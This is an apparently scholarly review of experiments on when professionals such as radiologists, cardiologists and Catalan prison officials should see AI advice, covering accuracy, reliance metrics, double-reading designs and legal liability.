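Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, report that doctors are more accurate when they see the AI's answer from the start. In one of their studies, 12 radiologists read 240 knee scans with a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Each radiologist worked in both orders. For half the scans in each order, a heat map showed which parts of the image the AI had treated as most relevant.

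In the other study, 44 heart doctors diagnosed 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The simulated AI was right on 70 percent of them. Here 21 doctors answered first and 23 saw the advice from the start. After answering with the advice in view, both groups read a written explanation and could revise again. These are the percentages of correct diagnoses:

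| Readers | Unaided | First answer, then AI | AI from the start | First answer, then AI, with explanation | AI from the start, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans, less specialised | 77 | 84 | 81 | 73 | 83 |
| Knee scans, more specialised | 81 | 85 | 85 | 80 | 86 |
| ECGs, novices | 45 | 63 | 83 | 67 | 82 |
| ECGs, experts | 66 | 68 | 82 | 69 | 82 |

For the knee scans, early advice was better overall (p = .033), but the advantage came entirely from scans with heat maps. Without a heat map, the radiologists did as well or slightly better when they answered before seeing the advice. With a heat map, their accuracy after answering first fell slightly below their unaided accuracy. The study therefore doesn't support showing advice early in software that gives no explanation for it. Cabitza and colleagues suspect that explanations made the radiologists trust the AI more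 whether it was right or wrong, but that doesn't explain why accuracy suffered only when they answered first. With so few radiologists, none of the comparisons between individual conditions was significant.

The effect on ECG readings was much larger. Before any explanation, novices did 20 points better with early advice and experts 14 points better. The novices' score of 83 percent is surprisingly high. The AI was right on 14 of the 20 ECGs, so a novice who accepted all of its correct answers would still have to get 43 percent of the other six right to reach that score. Novices working alone were right only 45 percent of the time, so they would have had to accept all the correct advice and been hurt very little by the wrong advice. In most experiments, wrong advice hurt lay participants considerably. The doctors with early advice never gave an unaided answer, so we can't check whether they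 were better at reading ECGs than the other group.

Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, found a similar advantage for early advice with breast ultrasound. They call the concurrent design "independent" and the independent-first design "sequential". Three radiologists rated how likely each of 500 lumps was to be cancer. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a radiologist rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless lump. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

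| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided first answer | 0.762 | 0.754 | 0.733 |
| After then seeing the AI's rating | 0.794 | 0.767 | 0.786 |
| AI's rating shown from the start | 0.821 | 0.831 | 0.799 |

The AI alone scored 0.865. Every radiologist improved more when the rating came with the image, and only those improvements were statistically significant. The researchers compared each order with unaided reading but didn't compare the two orders directly, so this doesn't show that the orders differ significantly. For the first and third radiologists, the confidence intervals for the two orders overlap a good deal.

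A more serious problem is that all three radiologists answered before seeing the AI's advice in the first session, and were given the advice early only in the second, four weeks later. By then they had seen every image and the AI's rating of it, and had practised using the AI on 500 cases. Barinov and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't balance the order of the sessions. The lead author also worked for the software's vendor, Koios Medical, which is a reason to want the study repeated independently.

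Their explanation is still useful for comparing studies. Earlier research on software that marks suspicious areas had found little difference between the orders. Barinov and colleagues argue that in that task the radiologist and the software each list places to check, and combining the lists gives much the same result whichever comes first. In diagnosis, advice that comes second may contradict a conclusion the radiologist has already reached, so she has more reason to resist it.

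Early advice also made professionals' judgments more alike. In the ultrasound study, the correlation between the first two radiologists' ratings rose from 0.55 unaided to 0.63 when they answered first and 0.72 when the AI's rating came with the image. The veterinary radiologists also agreed with one another more in the concurrent group. A hospital that has two people read each scan relies on them to make different mistakes, so the second reading is less of a safeguard if both follow the same program.

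### Does expertise change the effect?

Not every experiment with doctors favours early advice. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians diagnosed cases while thinking aloud. They did best when the AI's advice came after their own diagnosis, less well when it came with the clinical information, and worst without AI. The physicians who answered first processed the clinical information more thoroughly, were better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, and gained more from good advice that contradicted them. So professional training doesn't by itself make people ignore advice that comes second. Thinking aloud may have contributed, since physicians who have to voice their own reasoning have less opportunity to skim the AI's.

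Case difficulty may explain some of the conflict. *The Devil's Advocate* describes an experiment in which 30 experienced rehabilitation doctors diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos, sometimes answering before they saw the AI's advice and sometimes after. Answering first helped them with cases of medium difficulty but could make them worse on difficult ones. The researchers attribute the harm to professional identity, arguing that senior doctors' standing depends on their own judgment and is threatened when a machine contradicts them.

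The break-even rule suggests a simpler explanation. Doctors are right less often on difficult cases, so keeping their own answer is more likely to be a mistake there, even if they are no more stubborn than usual. If a doctor is right on 80 percent of medium cases and 50 percent of difficult ones, and the AI is right on 70 percent of both, the same stubbornness will raise her accuracy on the medium cases and lower it on the difficult ones. To show that threatened identity plays a part, a researcher would need to find that doctors reject the AI more often on difficult cases than their own accuracy and confidence would predict.

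By the same reasoning, answering first should suit experts better than novices, because an expert's first answer is more often worth keeping. The direct evidence is limited. In the ECG study, the difference was in the expected direction, with early advice helping novices 6 points more than it helped experts, but the margin of error is about 9 points. On the knee scans without heat maps, the difference was in the opposite direction. Everett and colleagues found that accounting for the doctors' level of training didn't change their result.

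Comparing these studies with the ones on lay people doesn't settle the question either, because no experiment here gave professionals and lay people the same task in both orders. The veterinary radiologists differed from Yan's trainees in expertise, and also in the kind of advice they saw, how often it was wrong, and how many answers they would have had to reopen to act on it.

### How many professionals a study needs

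The eight radiologists kept about 95 percent of the first answers that conflicted with the program's. With a result that large, a sample of eight is enough to show that people using that particular software rarely revised their answers, but it is too small to measure the small gains and losses on which the break-even point depends.

Judging by the variation among the veterinary radiologists, a researcher would need roughly 80 radiologists in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 4-point gain on wrong advice at the 5 percent significance level. Even then, the estimated break-even point would be uncertain by about 20 percentage points in either direction. The researcher would need fewer radiologists if each worked in both orders, provided that half started with each order and that they saw different cases in the two.

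*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) shows that researchers can recruit larger samples. It analyses readings of 324 patient cases by 227 radiologists, more than ten times the number of radiologists Fogliato and colleagues had. Most of them (159) read separate cases with and without AI, which measures the benefit of the AI but not the effect of answering first. Another 35 read 50 cases and then reviewed the same cases with AI, so any improvement combines the effect of the AI with that of a second look. To isolate the effect of order, researchers would have to randomise it in a sample of this size.

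## How AI advice reaches people at work

A large enough experiment could show how seeing AI advice before or after making their own judgment affects professionals. To apply the result to a workplace, a researcher also has to know what people there see first, and neither laboratory design covers all the possibilities.

### What people see first

Prisons in Catalonia, Spain, use a risk assessment system called RisCanvi when they decide on temporary leave, parole and transfers. Agudo and colleagues modelled their experiment on this system. In their account, officials see its risk rating and confirm or modify it without ever stating a judgment of their own, which sounds like a concurrent design.

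*El uso del RisCanvi en la toma de decisiones penitenciarias* (Alemán Aróstegui, 2023) describes a longer process, drawing on 20 interviews with prison staff, administrators, judges, prosecutors and lawyers. In the full version of RisCanvi, a legal specialist, a psychologist, an educator and a social worker collect information about the inmate and enter evidence on 43 risk factors, such as drug abuse, earlier violence and lack of family support. An official called a validator then marks each factor as present, probable or absent. The program rates the inmate's risk of five outcomes, including violent reoffending and self-harm, only after the validator has finished.

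The staff therefore know the inmate before they see a rating, though they haven't recorded an overall judgment. Participants in the experiment by Agudo and colleagues similarly read all the witness statements before the AI's rating appeared. Validators know less, because they seldom meet the inmates and usually work alone from their colleagues' entries. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports 750 daily users, about 100 of them validators.

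Ratings expire after six months, so sometimes there is no current rating to see. Of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022, 5,785 had no valid rating at the time, according to the Catalan newspaper Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025).

People who label data for training AI often start from a model's label. For example, someone marking cars in street photographs may open an image that already has boxes around the cars, then move, delete or add boxes. Most of the labelling experiments that Gomez and colleagues counted are set up this way.

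Medical imaging has several arrangements. Kocak and Cuocolo (2026), in *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, review the main ones:

| Arrangement | What happens first | When the AI's output matters |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | The AI puts urgent-looking scans at the top of the list | Before the radiologist opens the scan |
| Concurrent support | The radiologist reads the scan with marks or scores in view | During the reading |
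| Second reader | The radiologist reads the scan unaided | Afterwards, if the AI finds a discrepancy |
| Supporting reader (screening) | One radiologist reads the scan | Afterwards, when the AI's disagreement sends the scan to another radiologist |
| Additional reader (screening) | Two radiologists read the scan | Afterwards, when an AI flag on a scan that both cleared sends it to an arbitrator |

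Triage, in which software orders the list of scans a radiologist reads, has no counterpart in either laboratory design. In one clinical deployment that Kocak and Cuocolo describe, it cut the average reporting time for scans showing a blood clot in the lung from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. A radiologist who knows how the software orders the list has already received advice when she opens the first scan. If a researcher then asked for her first answer, it wouldn't be unaided, even if the software hadn't marked the image.

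AI agents carry out whole tasks, such as writing a program, and people usually review the finished work. To form an independent answer first, reviewers would have to do the task themselves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November 2026, that public models succeed half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and METR now estimates that it doubles about every 3.6 months. The tasks mostly involve software and have answers that researchers can check.

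A participant in an independent-first study of such tasks would have to work for more than three days before seeing what the agent had produced. If 40 people each did five of these tasks, their first answers alone would take 5,400 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. A researcher could instead ask reviewers to write down beforehand which tests the work should pass. This would take much less time and record their standards for the work, but it wouldn't show what they would have produced without the agent.

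### What a 3.2 percent disagreement rate means

Agudo and colleagues cite a finding by Saura and Aragó that officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2 percent of the time. A senior official told AlgorithmWatch that validators' decisions match the algorithm's result in at least 95 percent of cases. Agudo and colleagues think the low rate of disagreement suggests excessive compliance, and note that only 18 percent of inmates rated high-risk reoffend.

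A researcher can't tell from the 3.2 percent figure whether the officials relied too much on the ratings, because that would require knowing which ratings were wrong and what the officials would have decided without them.

Two people can agree very often without influencing each other, because most everyday cases are easy. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* cites studies in which radiologists disagreed on only 1 to 3 percent of X-rays when the mix of normal and abnormal images resembled daily practice. We might expect more disagreement about prisoners, since almost all the prison professionals Alemán Aróstegui interviewed found the risk factors ambiguous and subjective. Measuring how much more would require officials to rate the same inmates independently.

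The 18 percent figure doesn't show whether officials were right to confirm the ratings, either. An official who confirms that an inmate is high-risk is judging his risk, not predicting that he will reoffend. If 18 percent of high-risk inmates reoffend and far fewer of the others do, the rating is informative, and confirming it may be reasonable even for the 82 percent who don't reoffend.

The overall rate can also hide frequent disagreement about the ratings that matter most. Dribia Data Research's *Auditoria de l'algorisme RisCanvi* (2024), an audit for the Catalan justice department, found that the system tends to give low or medium ratings. For violent reoffending, the full version gave a high rating to 27.7 percent of the inmates who reoffended and 9.9 percent of those who didn't. At the audit's reoffending rate of about 5 percent, 50 of every 1,000 inmates would reoffend, and the system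 would give 108 high ratings, 14 to inmates who reoffend and 94 to inmates who don't.

If officials disagreed with 3.2 percent of all the ratings, they would change 32 of every 1,000. If all 32 were high ratings, the officials would have rejected 30 percent of the high ratings they saw. The true share is probably below this upper limit, because one of the two validators Alemán Aróstegui interviewed had only ever raised ratings. An overall rate of 3.2 percent is consistent with officials rejecting anywhere from none to 30 percent of the high ratings.

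The interviews also show how officials can disagree with a rating without overriding it. When one validator disagrees with a result, she first checks whether correcting the evidence or the scoring of the factors would change it. She overrides the rating itself only if that fails. Two of the professionals said that people sometimes word the evidence so that a factor is more likely to be scored the way they want. In both situations, the final rating may match the official's view because the official shaped it, not because the official relied on the system.

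All the professionals said that the rating sometimes differs from their team's view of the inmate, but several saw no need to correct it, either because they attach little importance to it or because they had entered the evidence properly. Staff can still recommend leave for an inmate with a high rating if they have a plan for managing the risk. Agreement with the rating therefore doesn't show how much it influences the decision to grant leave.

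Staff accounts also suggest real overreliance. Staff told Alemán Aróstegui that they lacked time to do the assessments properly and that people got through them by working automatically. One psychologist felt unable to question a result because she didn't know how the algorithm weighted the factors. An educator said he wouldn't risk going against a high rating for a sex offender. An official in the department that classifies prisoners thought staff corrected ratings less often than they should.

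These accounts are better evidence of overreliance than the disagreement rate, because they describe people setting their own view aside or not forming one. But interviews in two prisons can't show how common this is. *El Estado algorítmico*, a legal study that deals with RisCanvi, goes further, concluding that the human oversight required by the European Union's AI Act is ineffective in practice. It relies on legal sources, technical assessments and institutional documents, which can't show what officials would have decided without a rating. Ara reported that the Catalan government planned to update the algorithm in 2025, so the 3.2 percent disagreement rate may also be out of date.

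### What a first answer takes out of the work

At work, people can save time by letting the AI solve the case. In a study that asks for their own judgment first, they have to solve it themselves anyway, so the study underestimates the time saved and may even find that the AI slows them down. Suppose a radiologist needs 180 seconds to read an X-ray on her own and 120 seconds with the program's marks in view. If she reads it alone and then spends 30 seconds checking the marks, she needs 210 seconds. The program therefore adds 30 seconds in the study, even though it would save her 60 seconds at work.

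The direction of this bias follows from the arithmetic, but its size varies with the task. The veterinary radiologists in the study by Fogliato and colleagues were not measurably slower when they answered first. If an agent does a 27-hour task, a person who had to answer first would lose all the time the agent saved. The bias can affect accuracy too, because a radiologist who saves a minute on each easy scan can spend it on the difficult ones. An experiment that requires a full unaided reading of every scan will miss that benefit.

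Marks on an image also affect where people look. If a radiologist has already searched the whole scan, marks can't draw her away from the unmarked parts, so a study that asks for her judgment before showing the AI's marks probably underestimates how often people miss what the AI missed. There is little direct evidence for this. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists check mammograms on which a first reader, either an AI or another radiologist, had marked suspicious areas. When the first reader had wrongly marked a healthy breast, the second reader corrected the error in 193 of 394 readings, or 49 percent. When the first reader had missed a cancer, the second reader found it in 20 of 52, or 38 percent.

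The difference is in the expected direction, since a cancer that the first reader missed has no mark on the image. But it could easily be due to chance, and the missed cancers may have been harder to see. A proper test would have some radiologists read the same images without marks.

Many people at work can also decide whether to consult the AI. In focus groups for *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022), professionals said they valued a risk assessment tool for double-checking their predictions in particularly difficult cases. For people who work like this, an experiment that shows advice on every case will overestimate the share of their decisions that the AI influences. It may also underestimate how closely they follow advice they have asked for. The face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues gives some evidence of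 this, though participants probably asked for advice when they were unsure.

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, studied the effect of adding a second opinion to an AI's advice. Participants decided whether film reviews were positive or negative. When they always saw another person's opinion as well as the AI's advice, they followed less wrong advice from the AI but rejected more right advice. In a later experiment, they could choose whether to see the second opinion. Those who asked for it at least once relied less on wrong advice without rejecting more right advice, but only when the other person usually agreed with the AI. This suggests that people may respond differently to information they have chosen to see, but the evidence is indirect because the AI's advice was always visible and participants chose only whether to see the second opinion.

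In some workplaces, staff can't choose whether to get AI advice. Catalan prison boards can't decide on leave or parole without a RisCanvi assessment, so an experiment that shows every participant a rating is realistic in that respect.

When the AI supplies a draft, the person edits it. In an independent-first study, she produces her own version before comparing the two, so the study will probably underestimate how much of the AI's work, including its mistakes, survives into the final version. Suppose a labeller working alone would outline a tumour as 16 millimetres wide, and the model's outline is 20. If she sees the model's outline first and finds it acceptable, she may leave it at 20. If she has already drawn her own, she can see the difference and may settle on 17.

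None of the experiments on order described so far used a long draft. The closest evidence comes from the prisons, where the two validators complained that staff sometimes copied old evidence into a new assessment without updating it. People wrote that text, not an AI, but the shortcut is the same. The results on yes/no advice don't carry over directly to drafts, because someone editing a draft can accept nine sentences and change the tenth.

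People form habits over months of using a system, but most experiments last one session. The usual worry is that people who always see advice will stop examining cases carefully and lose the skill to do so. Experiments that require an initial answer on every case give people regular practice, so even a long study of this kind would probably underestimate the loss. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) cites an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies as a sign that the risk is real, but also mentions evidence that occasional AI use can help people learn.

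Experience can also make people more sceptical. One RisCanvi validator routinely raises the ratings of sex offenders because she finds the system rates them too low, and lowers others when she thinks it gives too much weight to facts an inmate can't change. A newcomer in a one-hour experiment couldn't have learned to make either correction. We therefore can't assume that people at work rely on an AI more than experiment participants do.

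### Work that requires a first judgment

The independent-first design is realistic for second-reader software. The radiologist reads the scan, the software then shows what she may have missed, and she revises her report or leaves it. In one version that Kocak and Cuocolo describe, the software compares her report with its own findings and alerts her only if they differ. An experiment on that version should show advice only when the participant and the software disagree, as Kokje and colleagues did with faces.

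In double reading of mammograms, two radiologists typically interpret each case independently, and an arbitration step resolves any disagreement. Laboratories that grade images for clinical trials often use two readers as well, according to *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, which tests an AI as one of the two readers of eye photographs. Readers in these workplaces give a first answer, as participants in the experiments do, but they may never revise it, because someone else resolves the disagreement. Experiments that measure how often people change their own answers may therefore measure a step that these workplaces don't have.

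Screening programmes also differ in what the second reader sees. The radiologists in the study by Sossavi and colleagues could see the first reader's marks, so they received the advice with the image, even though this was a form of double reading. Their final decisions were right 80.8 percent of the time when the AI had read first and 85.0 percent when a radiologist had, mainly because the AI wrongly marked more healthy breasts.

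However, when the first reading was wrong, the odds that second readers overturned it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Sossavi and colleagues interpret this as closer scrutiny of the AI. The AI's mistakes may also have been easier to recognise, since many were marks on harmless calcium deposits. Second readers dismissed 63 percent of the AI's false marks on large deposits but only 21 percent of those on harmless masses. In half the cases, they also didn't know whether the first reader was an AI, so deliberate distrust is less likely to be the full explanation. Telling them did raise the share of errors they corrected from 13.6 to 19.1 percent.

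### Two independent judgments and a tie-breaker

Berger and colleagues argue that more workplaces should keep the person's judgment independent. They propose a "hybrid confirmation tree," in which a person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If the two answers match, that answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's advice.

One study tested a way of combining human and AI judgments on 10 existing datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions about skin cancer, colonoscopy, fake videos, reoffending and other matters. It paired people who had judged the same case without AI, and worked out what each pair would have decided together with the AI. In all 10 datasets, this procedure was more accurate than people who received AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

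The improvement came from cases where the AI was right. When the AI correctly contradicted people's own judgment, they adopted its answer only 34 percent of the time, whereas an independent tie-breaker sided with it 71 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong, the tie-breaker rejected its answer 47 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for people who received advice. Overall, the tree was about 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. By the break-even rule, the tree is the better choice if the AI is right more than about 53 percent of the time, provided these effects stay the same. Across these datasets, the AI was right 77 percent of the time.

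The cost is the second person's time. The next table divides the extra human judgments by the extra right decisions, using the figures that Berger and colleagues report for each dataset:

| Dataset | Gain over AI advice (points) | Extra judgments per 100 cases | Extra judgments per extra right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrest | 5.8 | 38 | 7 |
| Fake hotel reviews | 6.6 | 49 | 7 |
| Skin cancer, 24 cases | 4.7 | 35 | 7 |
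| Colonoscopy, experts | 2.2 | 20 | 9 |
| Fake videos | 4.6 | 42 | 9 |
| Skin cancer, 196 cases | 3.3 | 33 | 10 |
| Book reviews | 2.2 | 22 | 10 |
| News headlines | 3.0 | 48 | 16 |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 1.1 | 25 | 22 |
| Beer reviews | 0.3 | 30 | about 110 |

Seven to ten extra readings for one more correct cancer diagnosis may well be worthwhile, but 110 readings to classify one more beer review correctly are not. Several of the gains are uncertain, and the data for the beer reviews, news headlines and smaller skin cancer dataset are also compatible with no gain.

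Counting judgments leaves out any time that advice saves. Suppose a reading takes three minutes without advice and two with it. For 1,000 cases, one person with advice needs about 33 hours, while the tree needs 60 to 75. But the tree would save time in a screening programme where two people already read every case, because it needs only 1.2 to 1.5 readings per case. The supporting-reader arrangement in mammography works in much the same way. In a simulation that Kocak and Cuocolo describe, it removed up to 87 percent of second readings.

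Hospitals can also choose who breaks the ties. Berger and colleagues found that the tree does better than AI advice when the tie-breaker has average or high ability, but slightly worse when the tie-breaker is a weaker performer. They suggest that junior staff make the first judgment and senior staff see only the disagreements.

The comparison somewhat favors the tree, because it gives the tree up to 50% more human judgments but doesn't test what a second person with AI advice could have added. The tie-breakers were also people who had judged ordinary cases without knowing they were breaking a tie. In a hospital, a senior doctor who receives only disputed cases would know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed, and might look harder or guess which of them had said what. A trial in a working clinic would have to test for these effects.

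The tree's advantage was 4.6 to 5.8 points on the rearrest, fake video and smaller skin cancer datasets, which come from experiments where people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. On four other datasets, from experiments where separate groups worked with and without AI, the advantage was 0.3, 2.2, 3.0 and 6.6 points. The tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion, but some of the tree's advantage may come from comparing it with people who had already committed to an answer and were reluctant to change it. The rearrest experiment also had a group that saw the AI's prediction from the start, but Berger and colleagues left that group out. Including it would show how the tree compares with the way many workplaces present advice.

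Another limit is that an independent human judgment is useful only if the people can do the task reasonably well. On the fake hotel reviews, where the tree gained most, people were right 51 percent of the time and the AI 87 percent. By the formula that Berger and colleagues give, the tree would be right about 70 percent of the time, so accepting the AI's answers would be far more accurate.

### Jurors and the radiologist who reads twice

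Hospitals may have a legal reason to ask doctors for a judgment before showing them AI advice, whether or not this improves accuracy. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment, published in the journal Nature Health in March 2026, in which 282 people acted as jurors in an invented malpractice case. In the case, an AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

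Half the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that the radiologist had looked at it both before and after seeing the result, and had found no bleeding either time. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a preprint of the study, reports that 106 of 142 jurors (75 percent) in the single-reading group sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53 percent) in the double-reading group. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 11 to 33 points, so some effect is fairly certain.

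The reason is less clear, because the second radiologist, unlike the first, both looked twice and formed a judgment without the AI. Participants may have given credit for either. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding a radiologist who looks twice, both times after seeing the AI's result. The participants also read a short summary on their own, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and discuss the case together.

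Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that reading twice will take longer but lower the radiologist's legal risk, and that each practice has to weigh the extra time against the lower risk. If many practices have radiologists read twice, experiments that ask for an independent judgment first will become more realistic. But a lawyer may later examine a radiologist's recorded first answer. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to take that answer seriously, and perhaps to defend it, that a participant in an ordinary experiment doesn't have.

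The experiment also covers only a radiologist who gives the same wrong answer twice. It does not cover one who correctly reports a bleed, then withdraws her report after seeing that the AI found none. If the patient is harmed, the record will show that she had the right answer and gave it up. Jurors might judge her more harshly for that than if she had never recorded a first answer, and a hospital would want to know whether they would before requiring one.

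## Measuring influence when advice is shown from the start

If a hospital's software shows its flag as soon as an X-ray opens, a study of that software should do the same. The researcher then has no first answers and needs another way to find out what radiologists would have said unaided. Those judgments can come from other radiologists, from the same radiologists reading other images, or from the same radiologists reading the same images some weeks apart. Researchers can also randomize whether the advice appears or whether it is right.

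### What the advised answers show on their own

Most concurrent studies report how accurate the AI was, how often people followed it and how accurate their final answers were. Schoeffer and colleagues show that, for yes/no answers, these three percentages determine the rest:

share of cases where people followed right advice = (AI accuracy + share of advice followed + final accuracy − 100) ÷ 2

For the radiologist with the 100 X-rays, this gives (80 + 80 + 78 − 100) ÷ 2 = 69 percent. Subtraction then gives the shares of wrong advice followed, right advice overridden and wrong advice overridden. A reader can do this even when a published paper omits the four counts.

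The percentages also limit one another. Someone who overrides this program on 20 images will get all 100 right if those are the 20 it got wrong, and 60 right if the program was correct on all 20. Choosing the 20 at random would give 68 on average. The radiologist got 78 right, so she did better than chance at choosing which answers to override.

Schoeffer and colleagues measure the quality of people's reliance by where their accuracy falls between the worst and best possible, given how often they followed the AI. Her accuracy was 78%, in a possible range of 60% to 100%, so her score is (78 − 60) ÷ (100 − 60) = 0.45. Overriding the AI at random would score 0.20 here, but 0.50 if she followed it on only half the images. Two groups that follow the AI at different rates can therefore get different scores without differing in judgment.

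To beat the AI's own accuracy, people have to follow it in more than (2 × AI accuracy − 100) percent of cases. That threshold is 60 percent for an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, and 80 percent for one that is right 90 percent of the time. Following the AI more often can therefore raise people's accuracy even when they have become no better at spotting its errors. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two kinds of explanation for an AI that is right 70 percent of the time, both of which raise people's accuracy from 50 to 60 percent. With the first, people follow the AI in 30 percent of cases instead of 50, but only when it is right. With the second, they follow it in 90 percent of cases, and every override is a mistake. The two explanations would look equally good in a study that reported only accuracy.

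None of this measures influence, since a radiologist who never looked at the program could produce the same percentages.

### Adding a no-AI group

The most direct remedy is to have a second group read the same images without the program. Suppose the two groups get these shares of images right:

| | No-AI group | Group with advice from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 80 images the program gets right | 72.5% | 86.25% |
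| 20 images the program gets wrong | 60% | 45% |

On the images the program gets right, radiologists would have been wrong 27.5 percent of the time without it. Advice raised their accuracy by 13.75 points, so it corrected half of those errors:

relative AI reliance = (86.25 − 72.5) ÷ (100 − 72.5) = 0.50

On the images the program gets wrong, they would have been right 60 percent of the time and were still right 45 percent of the time, so they kept three quarters of their right answers:

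relative self-reliance = 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75

These values match the ones calculated earlier from first answers, although here nobody gave a first answer. The researcher can also calculate the switch fraction without knowing which answers are right. The group without AI agreed with the program on 66 percent of images and the group with advice agreed on 80 percent, so advice led people to the program's answer in (80 − 66) ÷ (100 − 66) = 41 percent of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it.

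The same formulas work for both orders of presentation, so the results can be compared. In the earlier example with four groups, the radiologists who had advice from the start were right on 73 of the 80 images the program got right and 5 of the 20 it got wrong. Those who gave no first answer and saw no advice were right on 58 and 12. Relative AI reliance is 15/22, or 0.68, and relative self-reliance is 5/12, or 0.42. The radiologists who answered first scored 0.50 and 0.75, so the program influenced them much less.

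The calculation assumes that the answers are yes or no, that the two groups would have done equally well without advice, and that nobody abandons an answer because the program agrees with it. The last assumption can fail if people distrust the program, or if it gives a poor explanation for a correct answer. The next table keeps the final results the same but lets some radiologists move away from the program:

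| | Nobody moves away | Some move away |
|---|---|---|
| **Program right (80 images)** | | |
| Would have been right alone, and are right | 58 of 58 | 54 of 58 |
| Would have been wrong alone, but are right | 11 of 22 | 15 of 22 |
| Right in total | 69 | 69 |
| Relative AI reliance: calculated / true | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.68 |
| **Program wrong (20 images)** | | |
| Would have been right alone, and are right | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
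| Would have been wrong alone, but are right | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Right in total | 9 | 9 |
| Relative self-reliance: calculated / true | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.58 |

The researcher sees only the totals, which are identical in the two columns. When some people move away from the program, the calculation underestimates the influence of advice. If the other two assumptions hold, the results still set limits on the true values: relative AI reliance is at least 0.50 and relative self-reliance is at most 0.75. A negative value for relative AI reliance, or a value above 1 for relative self-reliance, means that an assumption has failed or the sample is too small.

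The main drawback is that this design needs a larger sample, because both accuracies are estimates and their errors combine. With the numbers above, and assuming independent decisions, matching the precision of an independent-first study would take about five times as many readings in total for relative AI reliance and about seven times as many for relative self-reliance. When the comparison fails, it is usually because the groups stop being comparable, for instance because more people drop out of the group that gets no help.

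A no-AI group also can't show which person the advice swayed on which case. On the 20 images the program got wrong, the average radiologist with advice made 11 errors. The advice added 3 of those, but nobody can say which 3. So researchers can't check whether people were unsure when the program misled them, or show a radiologist the cases where it misled her. They can still compare the advice's influence on juniors and seniors, or on sharp and blurred images, by dividing both groups' results in the same way. Any finer detail requires a statistical model of how each person combines advice with their own judgment.

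### The same people on other cases

Each radiologist can instead read some images with the flag and others without it. Comparing the two sets shows how much advice changes a radiologist's average, and differences in skill between groups don't affect the result. Each person has to read more images, but the study needs far fewer people. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, chose this approach because they were paying radiologists market rates, and separate groups would have been impractical unless the effect was very large.

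The comparison can mislead if the images with flags are easier or harder than those without. Suppose the images with flags are easier, so that radiologists would have got 77.5 percent of them right unaided instead of 72.5. If advice still corrects half of their errors, they reach 88.75 percent. A researcher who uses the other images as the baseline will calculate a relative AI reliance of (88.75 − 72.5) ÷ 27.5 = 0.59, when the true figure is 0.50. To prevent this, researchers can assign images to conditions separately for each radiologist, so that every image appears about equally often with and without the flag.

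Carry-over is harder to prevent. People may learn from the program and use what they learn on images without flags, as Green and Chen suspected of their participants, or they may get used to help and search less carefully when it is missing. Half the participants should therefore start with advice and half without. The researcher can then check the result by analysing only the first block of cases, where nothing has carried over yet. This check is less precise because it compares different people, rather than the same people with and without advice.

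### The same cases, weeks later

If the same radiologist reads the same image once with the AI's flag and once without it, differences in case difficulty drop out of the comparison too. No other method that shows advice from the start comes closer to supplying a first, unaided answer, because this one yields two judgments of one case by one person. But it doubles the number of readings and can take months.

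The two judgments can differ even if the flag has no effect, because radiologists sometimes judge the same image differently the second time. Suppose a radiologist would change her answer on 10 percent of images whenever she reread them. Even without advice, she would then switch to agreeing with the program on about 3 of the 34 images where they had disagreed, and to disagreeing on about 7 of the 66 where they had agreed. To separate this inconsistency from the effect of advice, some radiologists have to read the images twice without advice.

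The better-known problem is memory. A radiologist who remembers the AI's flag from last month isn't giving an unaided judgment now, and one who remembers her own unaided answer has in effect answered before seeing the advice. *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk* tested recognition under conditions meant to make it easy: 33 radiologists read ten chest X-rays and, at least a day later, saw six of them again mixed with six new ones. They said they remembered 50 percent of the repeated X-rays, but also 20 percent of the new ones. If they were equally likely to guess "yes" for any X-ray they didn't recognise, they truly recognised about 37 percent of the repeated ones.

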